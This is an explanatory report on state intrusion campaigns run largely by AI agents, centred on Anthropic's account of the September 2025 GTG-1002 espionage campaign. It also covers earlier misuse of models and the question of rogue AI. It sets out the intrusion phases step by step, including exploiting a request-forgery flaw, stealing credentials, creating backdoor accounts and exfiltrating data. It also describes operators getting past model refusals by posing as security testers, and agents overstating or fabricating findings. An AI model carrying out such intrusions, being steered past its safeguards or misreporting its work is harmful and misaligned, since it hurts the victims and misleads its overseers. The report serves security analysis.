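# State hacking campaigns run largely by AI agents, and what they show about rogue AI

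## What is a state intrusion campaign, and when can an AI agent be said to run one?

A state hacking group breaks into computer networks for a government or with its backing. An intrusion campaign is a series of break-ins by one group, for one purpose, against one or more organisations. Since 2024, AI developers and security firms have reported state hacking groups using language models, at first as assistants that answered questions and drafted code. In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic detected a campaign in which, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI agents carry out most of the steps of its break-ins. Security firms have since described more campaigns of this kind. If AI agents can break into a network, stay there and work around its defenders with little human help, the question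 is how much of that they could do with no human behind them.

Security professionals call a state hacking group an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The usual definition, from the US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *advanced persistent threats*, is an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defenders' efforts and is determined to maintain the contact with the target that its objectives require. The definition doesn't require the adversary to be a government or even human, so an AI agent can be compared against it.

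NIST also lists the adversary's possible objectives, which are to steal information, undermine an organisation's work, or get into a position to do either later. Some states also want money. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes the largest example on record, the theft of $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025 by a North Korean group the firm calls Pressure Chollima.

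### An invented intrusion

Suppose two countries are about to negotiate over fishing grounds. One government wants to know the smallest quota the other would accept, so it asks its hacking group to find out. The group chooses the other country's fisheries ministry as its target. The operators then do reconnaissance, listing the ministry's internet-facing machines, the software on them and the names of the staff. They find a remote-access server with a known flaw that the ministry never patched, and they use the flaw to get their first access.

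On that server they find the stored password of a maintenance account (credential theft). The password also works on a file server, and from there they reach the mail server. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. They then create an extra account that looks routine, so that a restart or a password change will not shut them out (persistence). They copy the minister's mailbox out of the network (exfiltration). An analyst who reads the language finds the memo with the smallest acceptable quota and sends it to the negotiators. The group keeps its account on the mail server for the next round of talks.

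Investigators usually describe such steps using terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It has 14 "tactics", which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains as things the attacker wants to accomplish at a given time. They include most of the stages above and some that were not in the fisheries story, such as setting up infrastructure for the attack, gaining higher permissions and avoiding detection. Real intrusions also go back and forth between stages.

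The catalogue starts at reconnaissance, after someone has chosen the ministry, and stops before an analyst reads the memo. People in this field use "tactical work" to mean roughly the steps in between, such as scanning, testing passwords and sorting stolen files. A claim that an AI did most of the tactical work therefore doesn't cover choosing the target or using what the group stole.

### Agents, frameworks and tool servers

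A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot scan a server by itself. An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and tools, and that then chooses and carries out successive steps itself. It works in a loop. The model writes a request, such as one to scan a ministry's remote-access server. Ordinary software runs the scan and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

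The ordinary software in that loop is the agent framework. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) call it scaffolding in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study from Anthropic; others call it a harness. ARTEX, a framework that appears in many recent attacks, is a Chinese-made program for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their networks and report the weak points. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives a model a command shell, a shared record of what the agents have discovered, and a planner that breaks an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The operator supplies the model, and the documentation suggests that models from several companies will work.

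A subagent is an agent that receives one part of a task from another agent. In the fisheries case, a lead agent might give the scanning to one subagent, the password tests to a second and the stolen mail to a third, then use their reports to decide what to try next. Agents often reach their tools through tool servers, small programs that each offer a model some function in a standard form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this connection. The group that Anthropic caught used mostly off-the-shelf security tools through MCP servers, whose functions included remote command execution, browser control and code analysis.

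The AI doesn't need to run on the victim's machines. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which, the security firm Kaspersky found, the model ran on the attackers' server. The program the attackers planted on the victims' machines contained no AI and only executed the commands it received.

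### Four degrees of involvement

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the six levels that car engineers use for driving automation, ranging from no tools to a system that handles every security task in all conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, collects others and notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what a system can do in tests. Someone investigating a break-in instead needs to know what the system did during it and whether anyone was watching. Four degrees of autonomy are enough for that purpose, and finer ones would be hard to tell apart from outside.

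At the lowest degree, the model is an adviser. An operator asks it how the ministry's remote-access software works, reads the answer, and does everything else by hand.

At the next level up, the model writes the program that exploits the flaw or sorts the minister's mail, and a person runs it. Most of the misuse that Anthropic has caught seems to belong here. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69 percent had used the model to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement. The type of product is a poor guide to how much of an operation the model ran, since 80 percent of these people had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool.

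At the next degree, the model is a supervised operator. The agent scans, breaks in and moves from machine to machine, but waits for approval before steps such as exploiting the flaw or copying out the mailbox. The September 2025 campaign worked this way, and so did one by Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group with links to China. Help Net Security reports that recovered transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign show the human operator stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese.

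Supervision can be much looser than that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) separates a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who sets limits in advance, watches and can call a halt. A case in Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* is close to the looser arrangement. The operator named a range of addresses, put three machines off limits, followed up on the agent's list of flaws and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". (Malbear Labs, which found the operation, did not link it to a state.)

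At the highest degree, the model operates unattended after someone names the ministry to target, or perhaps only asks for the quota. Evidence for this is recent and limited. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a first case, which the analysts reported in November. A framework on an exposed server compared the code of web applications before and after a patch, found the patched flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved between these steps. The configuration file had comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but the coverage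 does not link the operation to a state.

That is one stretch of an intrusion carried out without a person, which is much less than a campaign. Google still expects *sophisticated* fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. An agent that works unattended may also work badly. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an agent that received its instructions over a messaging app, then searched for targets and chose exploits on its own. All of its attacks failed, while the same hacker's manual attacks on more than 460 systems succeeded three times.

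An agent can reasonably be said to run an intrusion if it chooses the next step and carries it out across several successive stages, including after a step has failed. An agent working as a supervised operator can meet this test even if a person picked the target and approved the break-in. Running a *campaign* requires more, because somebody also has to decide which organisations are worth attacking, when to return to them and when to stop. An agent's autonomy can also differ between stages of one operation. For example, it might do reconnaissance unattended but need a person's approval before exfiltrating data.

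Attackers probably use approval points partly as a precaution. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts 47 offensive systems in the research literature and places 39 of them at its Level 3 of autonomy, mostly with no human approval. But attackers have more reason to be careful than researchers working on test networks, because a mistake inside a ministry can end the operation.

### Rogue AI and the reason for the comparison

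A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims no person gave it, outside the control of its developer or operator. An agent that runs a campaign unattended is not necessarily rogue. If the agent in the fisheries ministry works for a month without a message from anyone and then delivers the memo, it has done what the government that deployed it wanted. If it breaks into a neighbouring ministry to reach the mail server, it may have overstepped its instructions, but it is still pursuing its operator's aim. It would be rogue if it used its access for a purpose of its own, such as getting computers to keep itself running on, and its operator could no longer stop it.

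No campaign described so far meets that definition. People compare these campaigns with rogue AI because the agents adapt as they work, whereas scripted malware follows fixed rules and stops when a defender blocks the one route its programmer foresaw. *CAI Fluency* (2025) makes the same distinction between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, which adapts to a changing environment. Some malware is a hybrid of the two, such as the malware Google reported in November 2025 that queries a language model while it runs and has it write new code on demand.

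When it is blocked, a human group finds another route and comes back next month. Agents can now at least find another route. When security software on the European telecom's machines blocked the agent's tunnelling tool, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to. CrowdStrike saw the same behaviour in the Vapor Panda campaign. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes its judgment that this likely lets a single operator try more techniques on more targets at once than they could by hand. An agent-run campaign is thus as adaptable as one run by a human group but involves fewer humans, and a rogue AI's campaign would involve none.

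There are serious arguments on both sides about whether AI agents can replace the last few people in a campaign, as they have the others. The evidence is also stronger for the agents' adaptation than for their persistence. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that well-resourced state groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations.

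### Who can see what

Almost everything public about these campaigns comes from one of three kinds of source. The first is the model's developer, which sees the prompts and outputs on its own service. If the fisheries group had used Claude, Anthropic could have read the agent's requests and worked out who was deciding what. It would have had more trouble establishing whether the stolen password worked. It would have seen nothing if the group had used a rival's model, or run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on its own hardware. Anthropic concedes that it can see only Claude usage, but it wrote that its case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That is a plausible guess, but it goes beyond Anthropic's data.

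A security firm can examine victims' machines and confirm that a break-in happened, as CrowdStrike did at nine of the more than 200 organisations that Vapor Panda targeted. It is much harder for the firm to tell whether a person or a model chose the commands, since they may look the same either way. Speed is one clue, and iTnews mentions an ARTEX sequence that produced 27 events in 23 seconds. When AI is less involved, there may be no clue at all. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, a post from the security vendor Vectra AI, note that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where defenders cannot look.

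Evidence also comes from attackers' mistakes. The hacker whose agent failed at everything was discovered because the agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed his tools, session logs and targets to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. A server like that shows part of what a developer would see and part of what a victim would see. But much of it is the agent's own account of its work, and Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Malbear had more than 70 transcripts from the telecom attack, in which the agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had checked this with any victim. The files can also leave it unclear what the attackers did. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the security firm Hunt.io had a remote-control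 tool from the attackers' server but could not confirm or rule out that they had used it on the ministry.

Exposed servers are common enough to study. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the research firm Censys found 1,465 open ARTEX consoles and 32 open file directories on ARTEX machines. These servers are a skewed sample because careful operators, probably including the better state groups, don't leave theirs exposed. Google has an unusual range of evidence, drawn from its own Gemini models, the victims that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates and its tracking of attackers. It also sells security services, as do CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it describes.

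## What did state hackers use language models for before agents did the work?

Between early 2024 and autumn 2025, most state hackers used language models much as office workers did, to look things up, translate documents and get help debugging code. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which repeatedly concluded that the models gave these groups no new abilities. The exceptions came late in the period and include malware that got its instructions from a model and a criminal who had a coding agent break into networks for him.

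### The first five groups

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint investigation of five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already tracking the groups' infrastructure and passed signs of possible misuse to OpenAI, which closed the accounts.

Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, asked the model about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for use in the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with simple scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had been posing as universities and charities to get foreign experts on North Korea to talk. It used the model to find more such experts and to draft text that was probably meant for phishing messages, which trick the recipient into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group, also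 had the model write phishing emails. One claimed to come from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built.

The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, fixed scripts and translated messages. Salmon Typhoon asked about intelligence agencies, well-known people and regional politics, and Microsoft compared the group's questions to searches of the public web. Microsoft said the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

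In nearly all of these uses the model was an adviser, the lowest of the four degrees of involvement. Some groups also had it write code, the next degree up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Microsoft saw attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool" and had found no significant attack that used the models it was monitoring.

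### More groups and the same verdict

Both companies had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it held up for some time. Findings from Google, a competitor with its own model and means of tracking hackers, also supported it.

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, covers three more groups. SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, asked ChatGPT about software flaws and about themes that would interest government employees. It was also sending phishing emails to OpenAI staff, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The attachment would have given the group control of the recipient's computer, but OpenAI's defences kept the emails out of its corporate inboxes.

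CyberAv3ngers, which OpenAI links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the industrial controllers that run water and power systems. One of its attacks disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days in December 2023. The group asked ChatGPT for lists of electricity companies in Jordan and for the default passwords of industrial equipment. OpenAI said attackers would once have used a search engine to find most of this.

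STORM-0817, also Iranian, relied more heavily on the model for programming. It used ChatGPT to debug Android spyware that could collect contacts, call logs and locations, and to help write the server software that would receive this data. The spyware was fairly crude and unfinished. The group also got help with a tool for collecting details of Instagram users' followers, and seems to have tested the tool on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. In all three cases, OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group little or nothing it couldn't have got elsewhere.

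OpenAI found all three groups after tips from outside, so there may have been others that nobody tipped it off about.

Google's analysts had more leads of their own because they already tracked many state groups and could look for their activity on Google's services. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, is the widest survey from this period. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini.

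Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian use. It researched defence experts and wrote phishing material. Chinese groups were more interested in what to do after a break-in, such as how to move to other machines on the network, gain higher permissions and copy data out unnoticed. Google compared them to an IT administrator trying to streamline his tasks. North Korean groups researched cryptocurrency and the South Korean military. They also drafted cover letters, probably for the North Korean IT workers the regime places in Western companies under false pretences.

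Russian groups made little use of Gemini, and did so mostly to rewrite or modify existing malware. We can infer little from that about their use of AI in general, since they could have been using other companies' models.

Google distinguished between attackers who use a model to speed up their own work and attackers who instruct a model or an agent to carry out the malicious action itself. The overwhelming majority of what it saw was the first kind. A few hackers tried and failed to get past Gemini's refusals with instructions copied from the internet. Google concluded that AI was useful to attackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

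### OpenAI's reports of 2025

OpenAI continued to publish such cases through 2025, though not all of them were about hacking. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two Chinese cases, one involving an apparent surveillance operation and the other anti-American articles in Spanish. In June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described job applicants whose behaviour matched the North Korean IT-worker schemes. They had begun to automate résumé writing with scripts that called the model repeatedly.

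OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes a more telling case from the same month. It covers accounts that shared infrastructure with two established Chinese groups, Vixen Panda (APT15) and Keyhole Panda (APT5). Most of their requests were familiar by then: scripts, system administration and research on US military networks. But one user was working out how to automate penetration testing. The model would start from the results of a network scan and then, like an agent, propose each command based on the output of the last.

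OpenAI doesn't describe any attack that used this method, so the model apparently still only gave advice and wrote code. But the user was asking it how to build a system that could carry out operations with or without human supervision. Users on the same networks also set up models such as DeepSeek's on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American academics and think tanks. It used ChatGPT to write polite, formal phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. It also used the model to help with malware, and though the operators discussed how to encrypt the malware's traffic in detail,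 they protected it with only a simple fixed key. They looked into using DeepSeek to pick targets and write to each one automatically, but OpenAI couldn't establish whether they went ahead.

Users of another set of accounts wrote in Korean, and their activity resembled a North Korean operation against South Korean diplomatic missions, though OpenAI did not itself attribute the accounts to anyone. They seemed to use each account for one narrow purpose, such as phishing pages or a browser extension. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used against the diplomats.

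In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that attackers were generally adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. That was probably true of the accounts it had closed. But Anthropic had already detected the September campaign, in which a state group had built new methods around AI.

The companies' usual verdict of "no novel capability" also covers only whether a model let hackers do something they couldn't have done with public tools. That is a sensible test for a chatbot, but an agent could offer no new capability and still do the work of several people. Google came closer to describing this effect in January 2025, when it wrote that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume".

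### Malware that asks a model for its commands

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes malware that Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28, used against targets in Ukraine in June 2025. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

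The program presents itself as an image generator. While the victim uses it, the program sends written requests through the hosting platform Hugging Face to a Qwen model, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are requests for commands that will collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents into one folder. The program runs the commands it receives without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

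Ordinary malware would carry those commands inside it. Leaving them out probably gives antivirus software less to recognise, but it also makes the malware dependent on a service someone else runs. (Google thinks APT28 was using stolen credentials for Hugging Face.) Programmers working for the GRU probably didn't need help copying documents, so the group may have been testing the method.

PROMPTSTEAL uses a language model as a programmer, the second degree, except that software runs the code instead of a person. Nobody reviews the commands before they run, but that doesn't make the model an unattended operator, the highest degree. The malware's developers wrote the requests in advance and, as Google describes it, the results go to the attackers and not back to the model. The model therefore never chooses a next step, so by this report's test for agents, it isn't running any part of the intrusion.

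Google listed four other examples of malware with AI features, and none of them is stronger evidence of autonomy:

- PROMPTFLUX asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, in one version every hour. Google considered it experimental, with some features switched off and no ability yet to compromise a device. It did not link the program to a state, and the file names suggested ordinary criminals.
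- QUIETVAULT, which attackers did use, steals software developers' login credentials. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets.
- PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that has a model write its scripts as it runs, but only as a proof of concept.
- FRUITSHELL, also seen in real operations, doesn't depend on a model at all. It contains text meant to confuse security products that use one.

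Google called this malware a "new operational phase of AI abuse", but most of the state cases in the same report are of the older kind, and Google says they resemble what it found in January. APT41, a Chinese group, wanted help with code. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings.

Some uses went a little further. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to help it work in cloud systems it didn't know well. Google counted this as a productivity gain, but if the help let the group work on systems it used to avoid, it added to what the group could do as well as how fast. APT42 tried to build what it called a "Data Processing Agent", which would turn plain-language questions into database searches, for example to find the owner of a phone number or follow someone's travel. A human analyst usually does this work, using data the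 group already holds. Despite its name, the tool Google describes doesn't seem to be an agent that chooses its own steps.

Gemini's refusals had also become less reliable. In January, Google had reported only failed attempts to get around them, but by November it had seen a Chinese group get useful answers by lying about why it was asking.

Asking a model for help could expose the hackers' operations. An Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros, better known as MuddyWater, asked Gemini to fix a script that still contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. Google used both to disrupt the campaign.

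### Nine months in Vietnam, and an extortionist with a coding agent

Two cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 are more like the campaigns that followed. In the first, a Chinese group used Claude for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Anthropic believed the group had compromised major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic matched the group's use of Claude to 12 of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK.

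Despite that breadth, the case belongs at the two lower degrees, because Anthropic describes Claude's part as that of a technical adviser, code developer and analyst. A model can help with nearly every stage of an intrusion without running any of them, if a person acts on each answer. Still, the group apparently came to consult Claude almost every time it needed expertise, and did so for most of a year. That is a much heavier dependence than Microsoft and OpenAI found in 2024.

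The second case, GTG-2002, was criminal. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups it has caught misusing its models.) The attacker stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. He then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding ransoms of more than $500,000.

He used Claude Code to scan for vulnerable systems, harvest credentials and help get into the victims' networks. Claude also helped decide which data to steal. It then went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

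This makes Claude a supervised operator, the third degree, and the clearest example of one before the September campaign. It went beyond tactical work by also helping to put the stolen data to use, but a person directed the operation throughout. He had given Claude a file of standing instructions on how he liked to work, and he steered it as it worked. When Anthropic later reported on the September campaign, GTG-1002, it said the main difference was that GTG-1002's operators stepped in at only a few points, while people had stayed closely involved in the extortion case.

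The evidence for both cases comes from a developer's account, and Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check how far the break-ins got.

### How the companies described state use in 2026

By 2026 the same companies described state hackers' use of AI as an established practice, although the change had been gradual. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February and covering the last quarter of 2025, described attackers as "increasingly integrating" AI into their operations, but still saw the benefit as productivity in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* highlighted a stronger phrase, that language models had become "essential tools" for state-backed groups researching and targeting victims. In March Microsoft published new research titled *AI as tradecraft*, using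 the spies' term for their working methods. Two years earlier it had described several of its five groups as only exploring the technology.

The bigger change was that some groups began using models for expert work that went beyond office productivity. In 2024 they had mostly asked Gemini about flaws that were already public. A later Google report describes groups linked to China and North Korea using models to discover and exploit new flaws, and feeding the models specialised security data to improve the results.

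*Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarises research by Google's threat intelligence group for the second quarter of the year. Larsen, a member of the group, wrote that attackers were moving from experimenting with AI to using it on an "industrial scale". The group also reported the first case in which it believed AI had helped criminals develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. State-linked groups, meanwhile, had begun to run intrusions with ready-made agent frameworks such as ARTEX.

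## How did the espionage campaign of September 2025 work?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service. It traced the activity to GTG-1002, which was using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, several of them at once. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in a number of countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets.

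Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempts failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Graham gave the reasons in his written testimony; they aren't in Anthropic's November 2025 report. Anthropic had technical evidence from the infrastructure the group used to hide its traffic, and the targets resembled those that Chinese state groups usually pursue. The operators also kept to the Chinese working day, including the lunch break, and took Chinese national holidays off.

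The working hours suggest where the operators were, but not who employed them. The choice of targets is better evidence of a state's interest. The technical evidence might be better still, but Anthropic hasn't published it. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus", but it closely follows Anthropic's account, so it isn't an independent check.

The lunch breaks also show that people were working during the campaign, because an AI agent doesn't need lunch. Graham didn't say whether Claude continued while they were away.

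### The software around Claude

The operators had built an agent framework around Claude Code, which ran on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Claude acted as the orchestrator. It broke an attack into separate jobs, such as scanning for flaws, checking whether a stolen password worked or extracting data, and gave them to subagents, which were also instances of Claude. The operators presented the work to Claude as authorised security testing.

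Each subagent was told its own task but not about the wider campaign. The case is therefore good evidence of what the model could do, but little evidence of what it would have done if it had been told it was spying for a government.

The subagents worked through tool servers, which the operators had built around ordinary open-source testing tools such as network scanners, programs for attacking databases, password crackers and software for analysing compiled programs. One server ran standard tests to confirm suspected flaws. Another waited for "callbacks", which are connections from the victim's server to a machine the attacker controls. If an attack triggers a callback, the flaw is real.

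The framework also had to store the progress of each attack, because an intrusion can take days and a language model has no information about earlier sessions unless it is supplied again. Ordinary software recorded how far each attack had got, moved it from one phase to the next and collected the results of many sessions. An attack could therefore stop and resume days later without a person having to reconstruct what had happened. The framework kept each target's records separate so that the agents could work on several organisations in parallel.

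It isn't entirely clear how much of the coordination Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as the "orchestration system" in one paragraph and as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system in the next. Most likely, Claude planned the work within each phase, the operators' software moved the operation from one phase to the next, and people had to approve the most important moves. If so, Claude chose and carried out successive steps across several stages, which is enough to say that it ran these intrusions. But it didn't have to keep a plan going for days by itself, because the operators' software did that.

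Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign used no techniques unknown to security practitioners, and Anthropic found that the group's programming had gone into connecting existing tools. The group gained labour from Claude, which by Graham's preliminary estimate did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. He didn't explain how Anthropic reached that number, and it would be hard to check without knowing how many people the group had.

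### From a target's name to a way in

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the target and entered it into the framework, with almost no involvement from Claude.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked through its websites with an automated browser, worked out how users logged in and listed possible weaknesses. It did this for several organisations at once and catalogued hundreds of services. The operators started the work but gave Claude no guidance while it ran. Claude then gave them a summary, and they decided what to do next.

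In the third phase, Claude looked for a flaw it could use and tested whether an attack on it would work. Anthropic gives a timed example of this, in which Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The sequence went as follows:

1. Claude scanned the target and listed the services it could reach.
2. It found a server-side request forgery flaw. A flaw of this kind lets an outsider make a server send requests on his behalf, including to internal machines that he can't reach himself.
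3. It researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed through a callback that it worked and reported its findings.
4. A person reviewed the report and approved the exploitation.
5. Claude used the exploit to get into the network and establish a foothold.
6. It then listed the internal services and administrators' pages it could now reach.

By the time a person gave approval, Claude had already tried the exploit on the victim's server, since it couldn't have received a callback otherwise. The victim would have regarded that test as an attack. So the person's approval determined whether the group entered the network, but the agent could take earlier steps without prior approval that might have alerted the defenders.

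The approval was still a real decision, because a break-in commits the group to an operation that the victim may discover and trace, whereas a failed test may leave only an odd entry in a log. A person also had to decide whether the victim was worth that risk, which Claude had little basis for judging if it thought it was doing a security test.

### Inside the network

The fourth phase was credential theft and lateral movement. Claude collected passwords, keys and certificates from internal services and configuration files. It tried them on databases, log servers, stores of packaged software, and the interfaces between the company's programs. From the results, it worked out which systems each credential opened and with what level of access, and it mapped the network.

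Anthropic's two accounts of what people decided in this phase differ. In its overview, a person had to authorise the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its description of the phase, people reviewed the credentials, and Claude needed their approval only for access to "particularly sensitive systems". Perhaps the operators gave one general approval and then decided separately about the most sensitive systems. If so, Claude did most of its lateral movement without asking for further approval.

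In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described the attack's path through one victim's cloud network, the machines the victim rented from a cloud provider. This may be the same intrusion as the timed example, but Anthropic hasn't said so. Claude used a request forgery flaw in a public web server to pass commands through that server to the internal network. There it found administrators' portals, databases, log servers and a system for running automated workflows.

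Claude also collected keys for logging in to internal machines and credentials for service accounts, which are accounts used by programs instead of people. The service account credentials came from the cloud provider's services for issuing and storing them. Claude used these keys and credentials to move across the victim's cloud environment. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary workflow records, along with documents describing the company's internal systems. A person then took over and directed the download to the attackers' machine.

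Guru and colleagues add that Claude adapted its approach when it came across infrastructure it hadn't anticipated, such as a process for signing software packages to show that they are genuine. This is the most direct evidence in the case that the agent could adapt, but they don't say what Claude tried first, what it changed or whether the change succeeded. It could have come up with a new plan or moved on to the next standard method on a list. Both are useful to an attacker, but a new plan would be much stronger evidence that an agent could cope with a network nobody had prepared it for.

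The same analysis found that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, but 30 wasn't unusual, since several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk used more. The group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure covered 12 tactics using Claude only as an adviser, so these counts don't show how much of an intrusion the model ran itself.

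Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) points out that the ATT&CK catalogue has entries for scanning, stealing credentials and copying out data, but none for an agent that links these steps and decides what to do next. An investigator could therefore record each step of the intrusion correctly and still miss the unusual part, which was the agent's role in directing them.

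Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale. This isn't separate evidence of how autonomous the campaign was, because the score summarizes what Anthropic had already concluded. The scale awards more points for using agentic programming tools, and it also draws on Claude's grading of the attackers' skill and on the investigators' assessment of the harm.

### Sorting and copying the data

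The fifth phase was data collection, where Claude had the most autonomy, according to Anthropic. In the intrusion into one technology company, the operators told Claude to search databases and other systems by itself, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort what it found by intelligence value. In other intrusions, it extracted user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data without detailed instructions.

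Anthropic's second timed example comes from this phase. Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes:

1. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials.
2. It worked out how the database was organised and searched the tables of user accounts.
3. It extracted account details and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can try to crack.
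4. It identified the accounts with the most extensive permissions.
5. It created a new user account as a back door.
6. It downloaded the complete results to a "local system".
7. It went through the data for anything of intelligence value.
8. It sorted the data by sensitivity and usefulness.
9. It wrote a summary report.
10. A person reviewed the findings and approved the final choice of data to exfiltrate.

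In the example, Claude created the back door, an extra account, without separate approval. A defender might find such an account, so a careful operator could want to decide when and where to create one. The operators may have told Claude in advance to create it, but Anthropic doesn't say.

Some of the victim's data had already left its network before people gave the final approval, because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and had to read the data to sort it. Anthropic points out that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read. The approval covered what Anthropic calls the "scope and retention" of the exfiltration, meaning how much the group would take and keep.

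This sorting replaced some of the work that an intelligence analyst would normally do. In the fisheries example, Claude could have searched the minister's mailbox and ranked the memo about quotas first, but to do that well it would have needed to know what the negotiators wanted. Judging which of several thousand documents would interest a foreign government is harder than finding accounts with high-level permissions, which is fairly mechanical. Anthropic doesn't say how Claude measured "intelligence value" or how often the operators agreed with its choices, so we can't tell from the published account how good its judgments were.

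### How often people stepped in

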